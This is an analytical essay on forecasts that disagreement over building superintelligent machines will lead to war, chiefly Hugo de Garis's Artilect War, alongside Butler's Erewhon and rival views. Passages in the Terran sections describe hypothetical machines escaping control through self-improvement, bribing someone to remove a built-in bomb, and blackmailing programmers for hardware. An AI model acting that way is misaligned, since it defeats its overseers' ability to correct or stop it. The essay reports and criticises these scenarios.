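# Forecasts of conflict between supporters and opponents of godlike AI

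## What the forecasts claim and where they began

Several writers have forecast that people will one day be able to build machines far more intelligent than themselves, that disagreement over whether to build them will split humanity into opposed camps, and that the camps may fight. The best-known version is the "Artilect War" of Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who spent about two decades trying to build artificial brains. An *artilect*, from "artificial intellect", is a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. De Garis apparently coined the word himself, according to the language website World Wide Words. He divides people into *Cosmists*, who favour building artilects and accept the risk that the machines will destroy humanity, *Terrans*, who oppose building them because of that risk, and *Cyborgs*, who want to become artilects by adding artificial parts to their own brains.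 The three groups disagree about *species dominance*, his term for the question of whether humans or machines should be the most powerful beings on Earth. He expects the argument to end late this century in *gigadeath*, his word for a war that kills billions of people.

### Disagreement, camps and violence

Anyone who forecasts a war between supporters and opponents of godlike AI is predicting that people will disagree about building it, that they will organise into opposed camps, and that the camps will use violence. None of these guarantees the next, since people can disagree for generations without organising, and hostile camps can exist for just as long without fighting.

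*The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper by de Garis, predicts that the conflict would develop in stages. The debate would spread from technical specialists to the general public as household robots got smarter each year, and political parties would then form. After that, opponents would begin to assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and set fire to robot factories. Organised war would follow later.

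Each stage calls for different evidence. De Garis used to ask his lecture audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the danger, and they usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. These votes are evidence of disagreement, at least among people who go to such lectures, but very weak evidence of whether any of them would join a party over the issue, let alone take up arms. For these forecasts, a *camp* is a group of people who share a position on building such machines and act on it together, so giving the same answer in a survey is not enough. Signs of a camp would include organisations, money, and candidates who win or lose votes on the issue. It would also matter whether the dispute follows existing party lines or cuts across them, since people who are opponents on one question and allies on several others are harder to recruit to fight each other.

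Violence also varies in scale. *Anti-technology extremism* is support for violence against people or property with the aim of stopping technological development, and a lone arsonist can act on it. A war that kills billions needs armies, and therefore governments or groups with similar resources. De Garis's Terrans strike first because they expect to be helpless once artilects exist. This makes his Artilect War a *preventive war*, one that the attacker starts now because it expects to be weaker later. Even many arson attacks by individuals are weak evidence that anyone will start such a war.

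### Butler's machinists and anti-machinists

The story behind these forecasts is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to clocks and engines. He argued that machines had developed from the simple lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than animals or plants had ever changed, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. He concluded that humanity was creating its own successor. He expected the machines to be kind masters. People would be to them roughly what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live better than before, because the machines would still need people to tend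 them and make new ones.

Butler then abruptly changed direction, proposing "war to the death" against all machines and a return to the primitive condition of the human race. He added that if readers thought this impossible, that proved their servitude had already begun.

Other Victorians had related ideas. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century thinking about evolution and machinery, counts at least three authors in the twenty years after 1860 who wrote at length about machines that reproduce and evolve, and about what they might mean for humanity. In Butler's letter the enemy is the machine, but the novel he wrote nine years later describes a quarrel between people over machines.

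The narrator of Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) finds a remote country whose people destroyed most of their machinery some five hundred years earlier, after a treatise persuaded them to. Its writer admits that the machines of his own day are harmless, but he fears the speed at which they are becoming something else and wants to stop them "while we can still check it". He also admits that people stripped of every tool would die out within six weeks, so he asks only for the destruction of the last three hundred years' inventions. After a long dispute, the Erewhonians settle on 271 years.

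The treatise has opponents. Many people in the country seem willing to live as the machines' domestic animals if their food and clothing improve, and they point out that the change is perhaps ten thousand years away. Another writer replies that a machine is only a limb kept outside the body, so a spade lengthens its user's forearm and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. This writer loses the argument, and the country gets rid of its machines.

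In Butler's story, a reaction against the ban on machines nearly succeeds and leads to years of war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists", which reportedly halves the population. The anti-machinists win and exterminate their opponents. Butler jokes that they use every known improvement in weaponry during the war and devise several new ones.

Some reviewers of Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* thought that he was mocking Darwin, and Butler wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 to deny it. He called the theory that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said that he had first worked it up "for mere fun". In the novel he had meant to show how a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler had defended Christianity by analogy with nature. The letter is imperfect evidence of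 what he believed, because he was anxious not to offend Darwin. But he gave much the same account in public a month later, in the preface to the second edition, though without naming the book he was aiming at. Neither account suggests that he expected people to fight over machines, so he belongs in this history as the inventor of the plot, not as a forecaster.

Butler's characters nevertheless hold positions that later writers have taken up in earnest. The treatise makes the Terran case that people must act before the machines are dangerous, because afterwards it will be too late. The man with the spade is an early version of the Cyborg. De Garis does not list Butler in the references of his early essay on the subject, and may well have arrived at the same plot independently.

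### Hugo de Garis, brain builder

De Garis was born in Sydney in 1947 and studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics. He left Australia in his early twenties, taught mathematics to Cambridge undergraduates and worked with computers in Brussels. At forty, bored with industry, he returned to university there for a doctorate in artificial intelligence. *The Artilect War* (De Garis, 2001), a draft of the book he published under that title in 2005, describes the method on which he built his career.

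De Garis used a genetic algorithm to evolve a network of 16 artificial neurons that could make a pair of stick legs walk on a screen. Each neuron had a connection to every neuron, including itself, which made 256 connections. He wrote the strength of each connection as 8 binary digits, so a string of 2,048 digits described the whole network. The computer began with 100 random strings, built the network that each one described, and used its output to move the legs. It kept the strings whose legs walked further, copied them with random changes and exchanges of parts between strings, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times until the legs walked quite well.

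This method works even if nobody understands the winning network. De Garis considers that its great strength, because evolution can produce circuits more complex than any engineer could design or follow. It is also the source of his alarm, because people cannot predict how a mind bred this way will behave towards them.

In 1992 he moved to Japan, and the next year he joined the ATR laboratories near Kyoto to run the evolution directly on reprogrammable chips, at electronic speed. He promised an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. By early 2001 four of the special machines existed, and he said his work had reached nearly 100 million neurons. By then he had moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels that went bankrupt that year. He taught at Utah State University until 2006 and then at universities in Wuhan and Xiamen, where a four-year Chinese grant of 3 million yuan, starting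 in 2008, funded his attempt to build a brain of 15,000 evolved modules. He retired in 2010.

None of these projects came near human intelligence, so de Garis's forecast rests on extrapolation rather than on what his own machines could do. He was right to bet on artificial neural networks, which are the basis of the strongest AI systems of 2026, but engineers train them on enormous quantities of data instead of breeding them as he expected. De Garis describes himself as a Cosmist at heart, yet he was raising the alarm about his own line of work so that the public could stop people like him if it chose.

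### The essay of 1989

De Garis (1989) published *What If AI Succeeds?* in *AI Magazine* before he left Brussels. He predicted that the question of which species should be dominant would probably govern the politics of the twenty-first century, and he called for a world conference on it. He refers to the factions by name in an essay he wrote in May 1989, which the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* published the following year.

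*The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) begins by comparing AI research with nuclear physics. De Garis writes that very few of the scientists who first split the uranium atom in the 1930s thought hard about nuclear war. He feared that AI researchers were making the same mistake, although a bomb, unlike advanced AI, is stupid and people control it.

The argument then depends on self-modification. An artilect would experiment on its own structure and keep the changes that worked, and it could do so far faster than biological evolution. Its "moral circuits" might change too. Humans, being less intelligent, could not predict what a given change would do, so they could never be sure that the machine would stay friendly, whatever morality its builders had put in. De Garis accepts that people will also build intelligent machines that remain obedient, but he does not call them artilects. This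 settles a major question by definition. Someone who thinks that engineers can build a vastly superior machine and keep it safe is neither a Cosmist nor a Terran as the essay describes them, because that person denies the risk the two sides are fighting over.

In 1989, de Garis thought the decision on whether to forbid artilects was 20 to 50 years away, or roughly 2009 to 2039. He doubted that a world state able to enforce a ban would exist by then, and he expected armed forces to insist on continuing the research for fear that the other side would build cleverer robot soldiers. Yet he also thought the danger was a strong reason to set up a skeleton world government within a generation. He therefore asked readers to suppose that a ban was in place and to consider whether it should last forever. He raised the possibility that humanity has a duty to begin the next stage of evolution and that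 refusing would be a crime on a cosmic scale.

De Garis expects the world to divide over this question, and, as in *Erewhon*, the factions appear in his account after the ban. He names the Cosmists after the cosmos, where he thinks the artilects will probably go. Their opponents, whom he still calls "Terras" here, want to remain dominant on Earth and will resist at any cost because they believe humanity's survival is at stake. He compares the two factions with the capitalists and communists of his day and foresees a bitter conflict on a "planetary and military scale".

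The comparison is good support for the forecast of rival camps and serious bloodshed, but rather poor support for the forecast of gigadeath. A dispute about who should own capital led to parties and then to states with armies, which shows that an argument over an idea can produce camps. Wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions, but the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other in open war.

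The essay also suggests a way to avoid the conflict. Spacecraft might carry whole populations of Cosmist scientists to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and take the consequences. De Garis says some Terran politicians would think even this too risky, because the artilects might come back and would easily overcome any defences the Terrans had prepared. He added the Cyborgs and an estimated death toll only in the later writings, which set out the full scenario of the war.

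### Newer words for the same dispute

Few people outside de Garis's readership use the word "artilect". The usual term now is *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks. The artilects de Garis imagines would be more powerful still, with trillions of trillions of times human capacities, but the decision to build either one raises much the same question.

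*Successionism* is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. It overlaps with Cosmism, but a Cosmist accepts the risk of human extinction for the sake of the machines and may still hope to avoid it, while a successionist does not regard replacement as a disaster. The Erewhonians who were content to be the machines' pets held a similar view, though they expected to survive.

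*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and whose supporters want AI developed as fast as possible. An accelerationist is not necessarily a successionist, because a person can want fast progress for the medicines and wealth it may bring to human beings.

### The rival forecasts

Other writers have drawn different conclusions about the same prospect. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, which would leave no purely human side to fight a war. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected superior machines to move into space. According to Finney's summary in an online discussion, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997), Moravec also expected them to leave the Earth alone for some time.

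The American journalist Virginia Postrel argued in 1998 that politics was becoming a contest between people who welcome open-ended change and people who want to stop or direct it. The sociologist James Hughes predicted in 2004 that attitudes to technologies for altering human beings would form a new axis of politics alongside the economic and cultural ones. Another sociologist, Steve Fuller, expects the division between left and right to give way to one between people who embrace technological risk and people who guard against it.

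The philosopher Jonathan Birch expects the dangerous split to be between people who believe that AI systems can feel and people who are sure they cannot. Lucius Caviola, who studies the psychology of moral judgement, likewise warns that societies may divide over whether such systems deserve moral consideration and rights.

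## Hugo de Garis's forecast of an Artilect War

De Garis made his forecast at length in the 2001 draft of his book. He made it again, in a few pages, in the 2008 paper, which appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He never lists his premises in one place, but the two texts together come down to these:

1. Before the end of this century, engineers will be able to build machines with vastly more computing capacity than the human brain.
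2. Neuroscience will teach them how to turn that capacity into intelligence.
3. Nobody will be able to predict how such complex machines will treat people, so anyone who builds them accepts some risk that they will exterminate humanity.
4. Millions of people will want to build them anyway, with the world's largest industry and its strongest armies behind them.
5. Many other people will find any risk of extinction intolerable and will be willing to kill to remove it.
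6. The machines will improve slowly enough for both groups to organise, but the opponents will have to act before artilects exist, because afterwards they would certainly lose.
7. Both groups will have the weapons of the late twenty-first century, and a major war with those weapons will kill billions.

Besides its claims about technology, de Garis's forecast of war assumes that the machines will arrive slowly enough for people to organise, and that those who dread them will be willing to kill.

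### How much faster than a brain

A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, each connected to roughly 10^4 others, which makes about 10^15 connections. If each connection carries at most 10 bits a second, the brain's total capacity is about 10^16 bits a second.

De Garis estimates the machine's speed by extending Moore's law (the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two) until a single atom stores one bit. He expected this by about 2020. A handheld object contains around 10^24 atoms. If each atom can switch in a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), the object performs 10^39 operations a second. He gives that figure in the draft and rounds it up to 10^40 in the paper. A handheld artilect would then be 10^24, or a trillion trillion, times as fast as a brain. One the size of an asteroid would reach 10^52 operations a second.

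Ordinary circuits packed as densely as de Garis imagines would explode from their own heat. They erase information at almost every step, and in the 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing information must produce heat. De Garis therefore relies on reversible computing, in which each circuit element has as many outputs as inputs, so that its inputs can always be worked out from its outputs. The machine computes an answer, copies it, and then runs backwards to its starting state without erasing anything. Without heat, he sees no limit to a computer's size, which is how he arrives at computers the size of asteroids. Nobody has built a reversible computer on anything like this scale. His estimate is also better read as an upper limit than as a design, because it leaves no atoms for power, wiring or error correction.

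The larger problem is that switching speed does not measure intelligence. The figure of 10^40 is how often the parts of a machine change state, regardless of what those changes achieve. A computer that only counted upwards at that rate would not be intelligent. Some of de Garis's colleagues had accused him of forgetting this, but he acknowledges in the paper that the best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to the brain's 10^16 and were far from intelligent by human standards. He replies that brains exist, so some arrangement of matter does produce intelligence, and that molecular-scale instruments will eventually let neuroscientists find out which. He hopes for a general "intelligence theory" that would explain why Einstein's brain outperformed other people's and how to surpass it.

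The arithmetic supports the conclusion that hardware need not stop anyone from building a superior machine, but not the claim that artilects would be trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than people, because there is no unit for measuring that. Doubling a computer's speed halves the time it needs for a task, but may not enable it to do a task it couldn't do before. De Garis's forecast of war doesn't depend on these enormous numbers. The Terrans have reason to fear any machine that could reliably defeat them, and such a machine might be only modestly superior.

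### The Cosmist case

De Garis begins the case for building artilects with what he calls the "big picture". The Sun is one of some 200 billion stars in our galaxy, there are billions of other galaxies, and a human life lasts about eighty years. He asks readers to imagine an alien who visited Earth three billion years ago, when it held only bacteria, and altered their DNA so that they could never evolve into anything larger. There would have been no plants, no animals and no Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. Most people would call that a tragedy, although the rise of larger creatures was bad for a great many bacteria. De Garis thinks that permanently banning artilects would be a similar tragedy, and that we cannot imagine what they would create, just as a mouse cannot study general relativity.

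It's a good story, but it depends on the victims being bacteria, which have no hopes or fears to override. De Garis also adds a weaker argument to it. He writes that the universe wouldn't care if humanity died out, as though this made the loss a small one, but such a universe would be equally indifferent to artilects. The case works only if a Cosmist holds that minds are valuable and that greater minds are more valuable. That view is coherent, but it gives human minds some value too, so the Cosmist has to explain why a possible gain to one kind of mind justifies risking all the others. The most fanatical Cosmists in the draft answer that a single artilect is worth trillions of human beings, but they don't explain how they know this.

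The next argument is religious. De Garis regards the traditional faiths as superstitions that predate science, but he feels the longings that lead other people to them, which grow stronger as his friends die. An artilect would be a god he could believe in, because engineers could build it. He calls Cosmism a "scientist's religion" and compares the energy he expects from it to the energy Islam gave the Arabs in the seventh century. This argument for building artilects will persuade only people who share those longings. It matters more as a prediction about behaviour, since it's his main reason for thinking that some people would rather fight than give the project up.

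De Garis adds that people are born explorers, and that in a rich and peaceful world they would be bored without some great project. He also describes two forces that would favour the Cosmists whether or not anyone found their ideas convincing.

Money is one reason de Garis expected machines to keep getting smarter. He thought household robots, teaching machines and conversational computers would become the foundation of the world economy, with millions of jobs depending on them. Every institution would want its computers to be a little smarter than last year's, a process he calls "creeping Cosmism". The heads of the companies making these products would have their fortunes and egos at stake. De Garis had met such people at the World Economic Forum in Davos and thought of them as "mountains of ego".

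The other force, which he considers even stronger, is military rivalry. He expected the United States and China to compete for dominance, with neither defence ministry able to let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. Public protest might slow the commercial laboratories, but it would only drive the military ones further into secrecy. He also expected alarmed researchers to resign and recruiters to screen young scientists for their opinions, so the proportion of Cosmists in those laboratories would rise even if nobody changed their mind.

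This is the most convincing part of the Cosmist chapter, but it explains only why people might build artilects, not why they should. It also doesn't fit well with the rest of the forecast. An officer who wants better robot soldiers, or an executive who wants to sell more teaching machines, hasn't agreed to the replacement of humanity and would probably be appalled by the idea. Such momentum could produce artilects without many Cosmists, and the resulting conflicts might be between countries or companies instead of between two philosophies.

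### The Terran case

The Terran argument starts from self-defence. People may kill an attacker to save their families, and most would say that a government may kill some enemy soldiers now to prevent a much larger slaughter later. By the same reasoning, if artilects might exterminate everyone, killing a few million Cosmists to prevent that would be justified. De Garis's Terrans insist on zero risk, which means that nobody may ever build an artilect.

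De Garis's own method gives the Terrans a reason to be so strict. He expected engineers to evolve artilects, as he had evolved the network that moved his stick legs, because a brain has far too many connections for anyone to design by hand. Engineers can take an evolved circuit apart and perhaps see how it works, but they can't predict how the next one will behave. The Cosmists will therefore be unable to give a believable estimate of the danger. They may offer to test each machine in the factory, but the Terrans will reply that the test itself could be catastrophic, since a machine of human intelligence might improve itself beyond anyone's control while the engineers were still examining it.

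Readers of his early essays sent de Garis other ideas for keeping the machines safe. One suggested building in respect for humanity from the start, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm humans. De Garis considered this naive, because later mutations could undo the rule and a clever enough machine could remove it deliberately. Another reader proposed putting a bomb inside every artilect. He replied that this would give the machine a strong reason to regard people as a threat, and that it might bribe someone to remove the bomb, perhaps with a cure for cancer. An artilect spread across a network would be even harder to switch off, because the economy would depend on the network.

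These replies show that safety is difficult but not that it is impossible, and the Terrans' demand for zero risk depends on something close to impossibility. People can predict important things about a machine without predicting its behavior in detail. A weak chess player can't foresee a strong program's moves but can be confident that it will win. However, this confidence comes from knowing the program's goal, and the Terrans doubt that anyone would know an artilect's. Much of de Garis's worry also applies to neural networks that are trained rather than bred, because engineers don't design those connections by hand either.

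De Garis also gives the Terrans an argument he admits is less rational. People evolved to fear the suddenly unfamiliar, and he expects them to react to an almost human machine in the living room as their ancestors reacted to a strange animal in the cave. The Terrans would say that the fear is real whether or not it is justified, and that if billions of people feel it, their lives are worse. The fear could explain a popular movement, but the argument would justify banning almost anything that enough people found disturbing. De Garis thinks Cyborgs would provoke the same fear and that the Terrans would hate them about as much as artilects, so he doesn't expect merging with machines to prevent the war.

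De Garis writes the last Terran argument with the most anger. The Cosmists may be entitled to risk their own lives, but they would be risking everyone's, most of them without their consent. This is the best of the Terran arguments because it doesn't depend on a high estimate of the danger or a low opinion of artilects. Even someone who thought artilects would be magnificent and probably harmless could object to a few hundred enthusiasts deciding for the whole species. The argument strongly supports public control over the builders, but it is a much weaker case for exterminating them.

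### Privately Cosmist, publicly Terran

For about ten years, de Garis presented both cases in his lectures and refused to choose between them, until friends told him he was hypocritical to demand a choice from everyone else. He then decided he was a Cosmist. In the draft, he describes himself as privately Cosmist and publicly Terran. A complete Cosmist, he says, would have quietly got on with the work instead of raising the alarm.

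He had personal reasons for not being one. The Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he writes that he had lived with the consequences for years. He could lie awake thinking about the grandeur of artilects, then wake a few hours later from a recurring nightmare in which they killed his descendants.

Readers often asked de Garis why he didn't stop his work. He answered that machines of human intelligence were decades away, that robots would do a great deal of boring and dangerous work in the meantime, and that other people would carry on without him. He also asked himself whether he would continue if he knew for certain that billions of people would die as a result. He said the cold Cosmist in him would go on, but the rest of him found the idea repulsive, and he concluded that he would have to live with the dilemma.

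De Garis was warning against his own work, which usually makes a witness more believable. But the warnings also got him on television, and he was a founding member of Artilect Productions, a small film company that hoped to make a Hollywood movie of the story. He asked the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects. Singer replied that he couldn't decide whether de Garis was a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time", a remark de Garis himself printed.

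### From public unease to war

In the draft, the trouble begins with household robots that talk like small children, whose owners laugh at the robots' mistakes. A few years later the new models talk much better, and after several more upgrades the owners start to ask how smart the manufacturers will let the machines become. Clergy and local politicians take up the question, then national politicians do too once they see that it is popular, and governments appoint advisory boards. In the 2008 paper, political parties form at about this point, one for each of the three groups.

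In de Garis's forecast, violence starts with fringe Terran vigilantes, who sabotage the companies that build artificial brains and kill some of their chiefs. The leading researchers get bodyguards, partly for their own safety and partly to protect the companies' investment in what they know. Television covers all this heavily, but most people grudgingly go on accepting smarter machines as long as they hurt no one.

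De Garis thinks that once machines are clever enough to cause a serious accident, one is certain to happen, though he doesn't claim to know how. A household robot might poison its owners' drinks, robot soldiers might run out of control, or a network of machines might blackmail its programmers for better hardware. He thinks such an accident would turn the public against intelligent machines much faster than any pamphlet could. The United Nations would then try to ban machines above a certain level of intelligence.

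Some countries would refuse the ban. De Garis's example is Japan, which has few raw materials and might depend heavily on selling robots. Japan would lose its markets if it obeyed the ban while Korea or China ignored it. Countries that had accepted the ban might embargo those that hadn't. De Garis expects further accidents to wear down the resistance until practically every government is officially Terran. Enforcing the ban would be ugly, particularly if people could build an artilect in a basement. Universities would dismiss known Cosmists, the police would watch their homes, and fanatics would murder a few of them.

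De Garis asks readers to treat the rest of the story as speculation. If he were a Cosmist leader, he says, he would form a secret society and leave the planet. He rejects the idea of a Cosmist state on Earth because the Terran countries could destroy it with a single nuclear attack. The organisers would test members' loyalty with truth drugs, and several hundred people would then settle on an asteroid, pretending to be miners or perhaps a religious order. There they would work on artilects and develop a weapon to deter an attack from Earth, such as a plague of microscopic machines that destroys human brains.

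Eventually the Terrans find out. They threaten to vaporise the colony, the colony reveals its weapon, and the two sides try to deter each other, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did. De Garis supposes that this time deterrence fails. If the Cosmists win, they build artilects the size of asteroids. If the Terrans win, a new generation of Cosmists tries again some decades later, and he suspects that one of these attempts will succeed.

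The paper, written seven years later, omits the space colony. In this version, a world government probably exists by the middle of the century. The Terrans seize it in a coup and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million, but the Cosmists have read the Terrans' arguments, so they expect the attack and hit back at once. De Garis gets the death toll in both versions by extending a graph of deaths in major wars, which rose from about a million in the Napoleonic Wars to between 50 and 100 million in the Second World War.

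De Garis changed the plot, which isn't necessarily a fault. He says that the details hardly matter to him because many different routes lead to the same war. But each route requires rather special conditions. In the draft, the ban has to be harsh enough to make life on Earth impossible for Cosmists, yet so badly enforced that several hundred of them can leave with laboratories and advanced weapons. In the paper, the Terrans need a coup to take control of the world government. This suggests that they couldn't win control by vote, which is odd if most people are on their side.

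De Garis considered the possibility that the Terrans would win with relatively few deaths, by killing a few million Cosmists before they could organise. He rejected it because he thought Cosmists understood the technology best and so would be the first to see the conflict coming. He also considered an ending in which people get used to artilects, even as the machines overtake them, and the artilects then leave the planet. He calls this "definitely a plausible scenario" but thinks responsible Terran leaders would never accept the risk. His answer assumes that the public would follow those leaders into a war, but in his account of the years before the accident, people adapt to each new generation of robots and stop listening to the warnings.

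### What the audience votes can show

De Garis expected about 10% of his listeners to be Cosmists. When he first asked an audience to vote, roughly half were. He suspected at first that people were voting almost at random because the subject was new to them. So he rewrote the lecture to say more about the horrors of the war and to make a stronger case for the Terrans, but the votes still split roughly evenly. He then decided that people were divided within themselves as well as from each other. People told him they felt as torn as he did, and only a minority seemed to belong clearly to one side. Some of that minority told him he deserved to be killed if he continued, and he congratulated them on being among the first Terrans.

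De Garis's lecture audiences are a poor sample of humanity. They had chosen to attend a talk about godlike machines, in at least some cases in a university computing department, and had just heard it from a speaker who wanted such machines to exist. De Garis doesn't say how many people voted, when, or where. He asked for a yes or a no, so anyone undecided had to guess or abstain. Voting for a risk that seemed a lifetime away also had no consequences for the voters.

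The rewritten lecture was a sensible test, but the result doesn't favour his interpretation. If people had been weighing the arguments, a stronger Terran case should have persuaded at least some of them. Listeners with no settled opinion would be expected to split near 50/50 whatever the speaker said.

De Garis says the even split in the votes makes him gloomier, because two equal sides will fight more bitterly. But the split also conflicts with his account of the lead-up to war, where he guesses that most people will side with the Terrans when it really matters, since fear is stronger than an abstract vision. His scenario depends on that majority, because governments all over the world wouldn't ban artilects and hunt down their builders if half the voters were Cosmists.

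The two can be reconciled if opinion starts out even and the accident then changes it, but then the votes are little evidence about the war. De Garis responds to the suggestion that Cosmism might become so unpopular that it dies out by saying that a few hundred dedicated people in a colony would be enough to build artilects. If he is right, it hardly matters whether the Cosmists are half of humanity or one person in ten million. The danger comes from what a small group could do with very advanced technology, which votes in a lecture hall don't measure.

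De Garis also admits that he describes the two sides in black and white for dramatic effect and that real opinions will probably be spread smoothly between them, which weakens his picture of two armies. He still expects people to divide, because humanity must eventually either build artilects or not. But the ban in his own scenario is a limit on how intelligent machines may be, and people can argue for years about where to set a limit, who should enforce it and when to review it. When a reader asked why engineers couldn't stop just short of the artilect, de Garis answered that Cosmism was too inspiring for that. This may be true of Cosmists, but it doesn't explain why everyone else would have to choose between the extremes.

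### The timetable

In 1989 de Garis expected researchers to learn within two human generations how to use massive computing power in brainlike ways. The 2001 draft is much more specific, and some of its dates have passed.

| What de Garis expected in 2001 | His date | The position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A vigorous debate among intellectuals | 2000–2010 | It began, but reached a wide public only in the 2020s |
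| Storage of one bit on one atom | About 2020 | No ordinary computer comes close |
| An artificial-brain industry | On its feet by 2010, thriving by 2020 | There is a huge AI industry, but it doesn't copy the brain |
| Mature nanotechnology, with tiny robots that build things atom by atom | 2020–2030 | Nobody has built such a robot |
| The first "interestingly" intelligent machines | Not before 2030 | They exist already |
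| Machines of human intelligence | Probably not before 2050 | AI matches experts at many intellectual tasks, though not at everything |
| The Artilect War | Late this century | Still to be tested |

De Garis wrongly expected that nanotechnology would first reveal how the brain works and that engineers would then copy what they had learned. Engineers instead succeeded with trained neural networks and improved conventional chips, while the brain remained largely mysterious. As he had predicted, conversational machines caught the public's attention, but people used them on computers and phones, not as household robots. His expectation of a technological rivalry between the United States and China has held up well.

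De Garis accepted that rapid progress in machine intelligence could prevent the war. A reader had pointed out that if artilects developed fast enough, they would settle the question of their own behaviour before Cosmists and Terrans had finished arguing. De Garis thought this the most searching comment he received. He defined the "climbing time" as the number of years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the start of its explosive growth. If that is less than about five years, he says, there will be no Artilect War, though the machines might still fight humanity. Ten years would be long enough for the argument to turn into a war. He expected at least ten years, and probably several decades, because the brain is so complicated and he thought engineers would have to understand it piece by piece.

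Progress in AI hasn't had to wait for that, so his main reason for expecting a long climb no longer holds. When the climb began is a matter of judgement. If it began in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the five years would end in late 2027 and the ten in late 2032. If machine intelligence explodes before late 2027, the forecast of a war between human factions will be obsolete. If it doesn't explode until well after late 2032, de Garis's condition for a war will have been met, though his forecast would still depend on all his other premises.

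The change of order also affects how such a war would be fought. De Garis expected that by the time machine intelligence began to climb, spaceflight would be cheap enough for the Cosmists to leave in useful numbers, and that they would have weapons made by nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes in the next decade or two, there will very likely be no asteroid colony and no such weapons. Anyone who fought over it would have to do so on Earth, with weapons that governments already have or that AI helps to invent.

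### A religious apocalypse

De Garis openly calls Cosmism a religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, takes the idea much further in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), which compares popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He finds that both groups of writers feel alienated in the present world, long for a new and heavenly one, and expect human beings to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it. The AI writers give these hopes the authority of science. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci observes that belief in transcendently intelligent computers, and in people who copy their minds into machines, had become ubiquitous in public discussion of the subject.

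De Garis's book fits the first two elements closely. He finds everyday human life petty, regards the Earth as a prison and looks forward to immortal beings who will roam the universe. According to an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, which draws on Geraci's work, a period of upheaval must precede paradise in many religious accounts of the end of the world, as in stories about AI. De Garis likewise puts a terrible war before what he calls the "artilect era", and he suspects that the era will arrive eventually, even if the Terrans win at first.

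The third element fits less well, because Geraci's pattern promises believers a new body and a place in the new world, and de Garis's Cosmists get neither. They remain human and mortal, and the machines they worship may kill them. De Garis considered turning himself into an artilect, but concluded that the enormous additions would overwhelm whatever was left of him, so he might as well build one from scratch and regard it as his child. The promise of a new body fits the Cyborgs better, as well as Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with their machines.

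Geraci's reading helps to explain why de Garis found the idea so gripping and why he thought others would die for it. It doesn't show whether he is right, because a prediction that satisfies a religious longing may still come true, and the soundness of the capacity estimate and the climbing time doesn't depend on who produced them. The comparison also doesn't explain the Terrans, who strike first in de Garis's story. They expect no heaven and want only to stay alive. It doesn't settle whether the Cosmists would turn violent either, because people who believed the end was near have sometimes taken up arms but have often just waited.

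## The reply that merging with machines or leaving Earth will prevent a war

Kurzweil promises people new bodies, and if they can become artilects themselves, there may be nobody left for the machines to threaten and so nothing to fight about. Other writers hope that the machines will settle in space, or that people will get used to enhancement as they got used to medicine. De Garis rejects the idea that any of this would prevent a war. His most striking argument, a calculation of how fast an implant could work, is weaker than some of his simpler ones.

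### Becoming the machines

In WBUR's *Rise of the Machines* (2005), an American radio programme, Kurzweil forecasts that within a few decades computer intelligence will vastly outstrip human intelligence and then merge with it completely.

The case for peace is strongest if the merger is slow. Suppose a woman gets an implant that restores her memory after a stroke. Her son later buys one to help him study, and his daughter grows up with a better one. Anyone who wanted to fight the Cyborgs would have to decide which of the three was the enemy. Any dividing line would separate some people who were almost alike and perhaps related. The merger would also weaken the motive for war, because people who improve along with their machines need not fall behind them.

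De Garis heard similar arguments from his readers and listeners. One correspondent expected engineered Cyborgs of many kinds to gradually replace the natural human form. A listener at the University of Melbourne thought artilects might slowly join human life until having a human body no longer seemed important to being human. Another reader proposed copying human memories and thoughts into the machines, so that artilects would grow out of human minds. De Garis partly accepted this. He thought many people would agree to it to gain immortality, and that Terrans might find such machines less alien as long as the human part dominated.

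Kurzweil and de Garis both appeared in "Human v2.0", an October 2006 episode of the BBC science series *Horizon*. According to the BBC's summary, some people believe that we will download our minds and live indefinitely, while others fear that ultra-intelligent machines will destroy us. De Garis later advertised the programme as a clash of opinions between Kurzweil, the optimist, and himself, the pessimist. *BBC abandons science* (2006), a review in The Register, however, criticised the producers for featuring "four cranks" and leaving Kurzweil's claims unchallenged. De Garis also appears in *Transcendent Man* (2009), a documentary about Kurzweil.

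Both men expect machines to far exceed human ability and some people to merge with them. They disagree about whether the people who refuse to merge will tolerate others doing so.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who edited a journal issue on artificial brains with de Garis, also has doubts about Kurzweil. In The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, he contrasts Kurzweil's gentle future, without disease or scarcity, with the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's view that nobody can predict what will happen once a being ten times as smart as us exists. Goertzel leans towards Vinge's view and thinks Kurzweil plays down an "irreducible uncertainty". If he is right, that weakens the hope of a peaceful merger, because people would not know what a neighbour with such a mind wanted.

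### Everyone at the same rate

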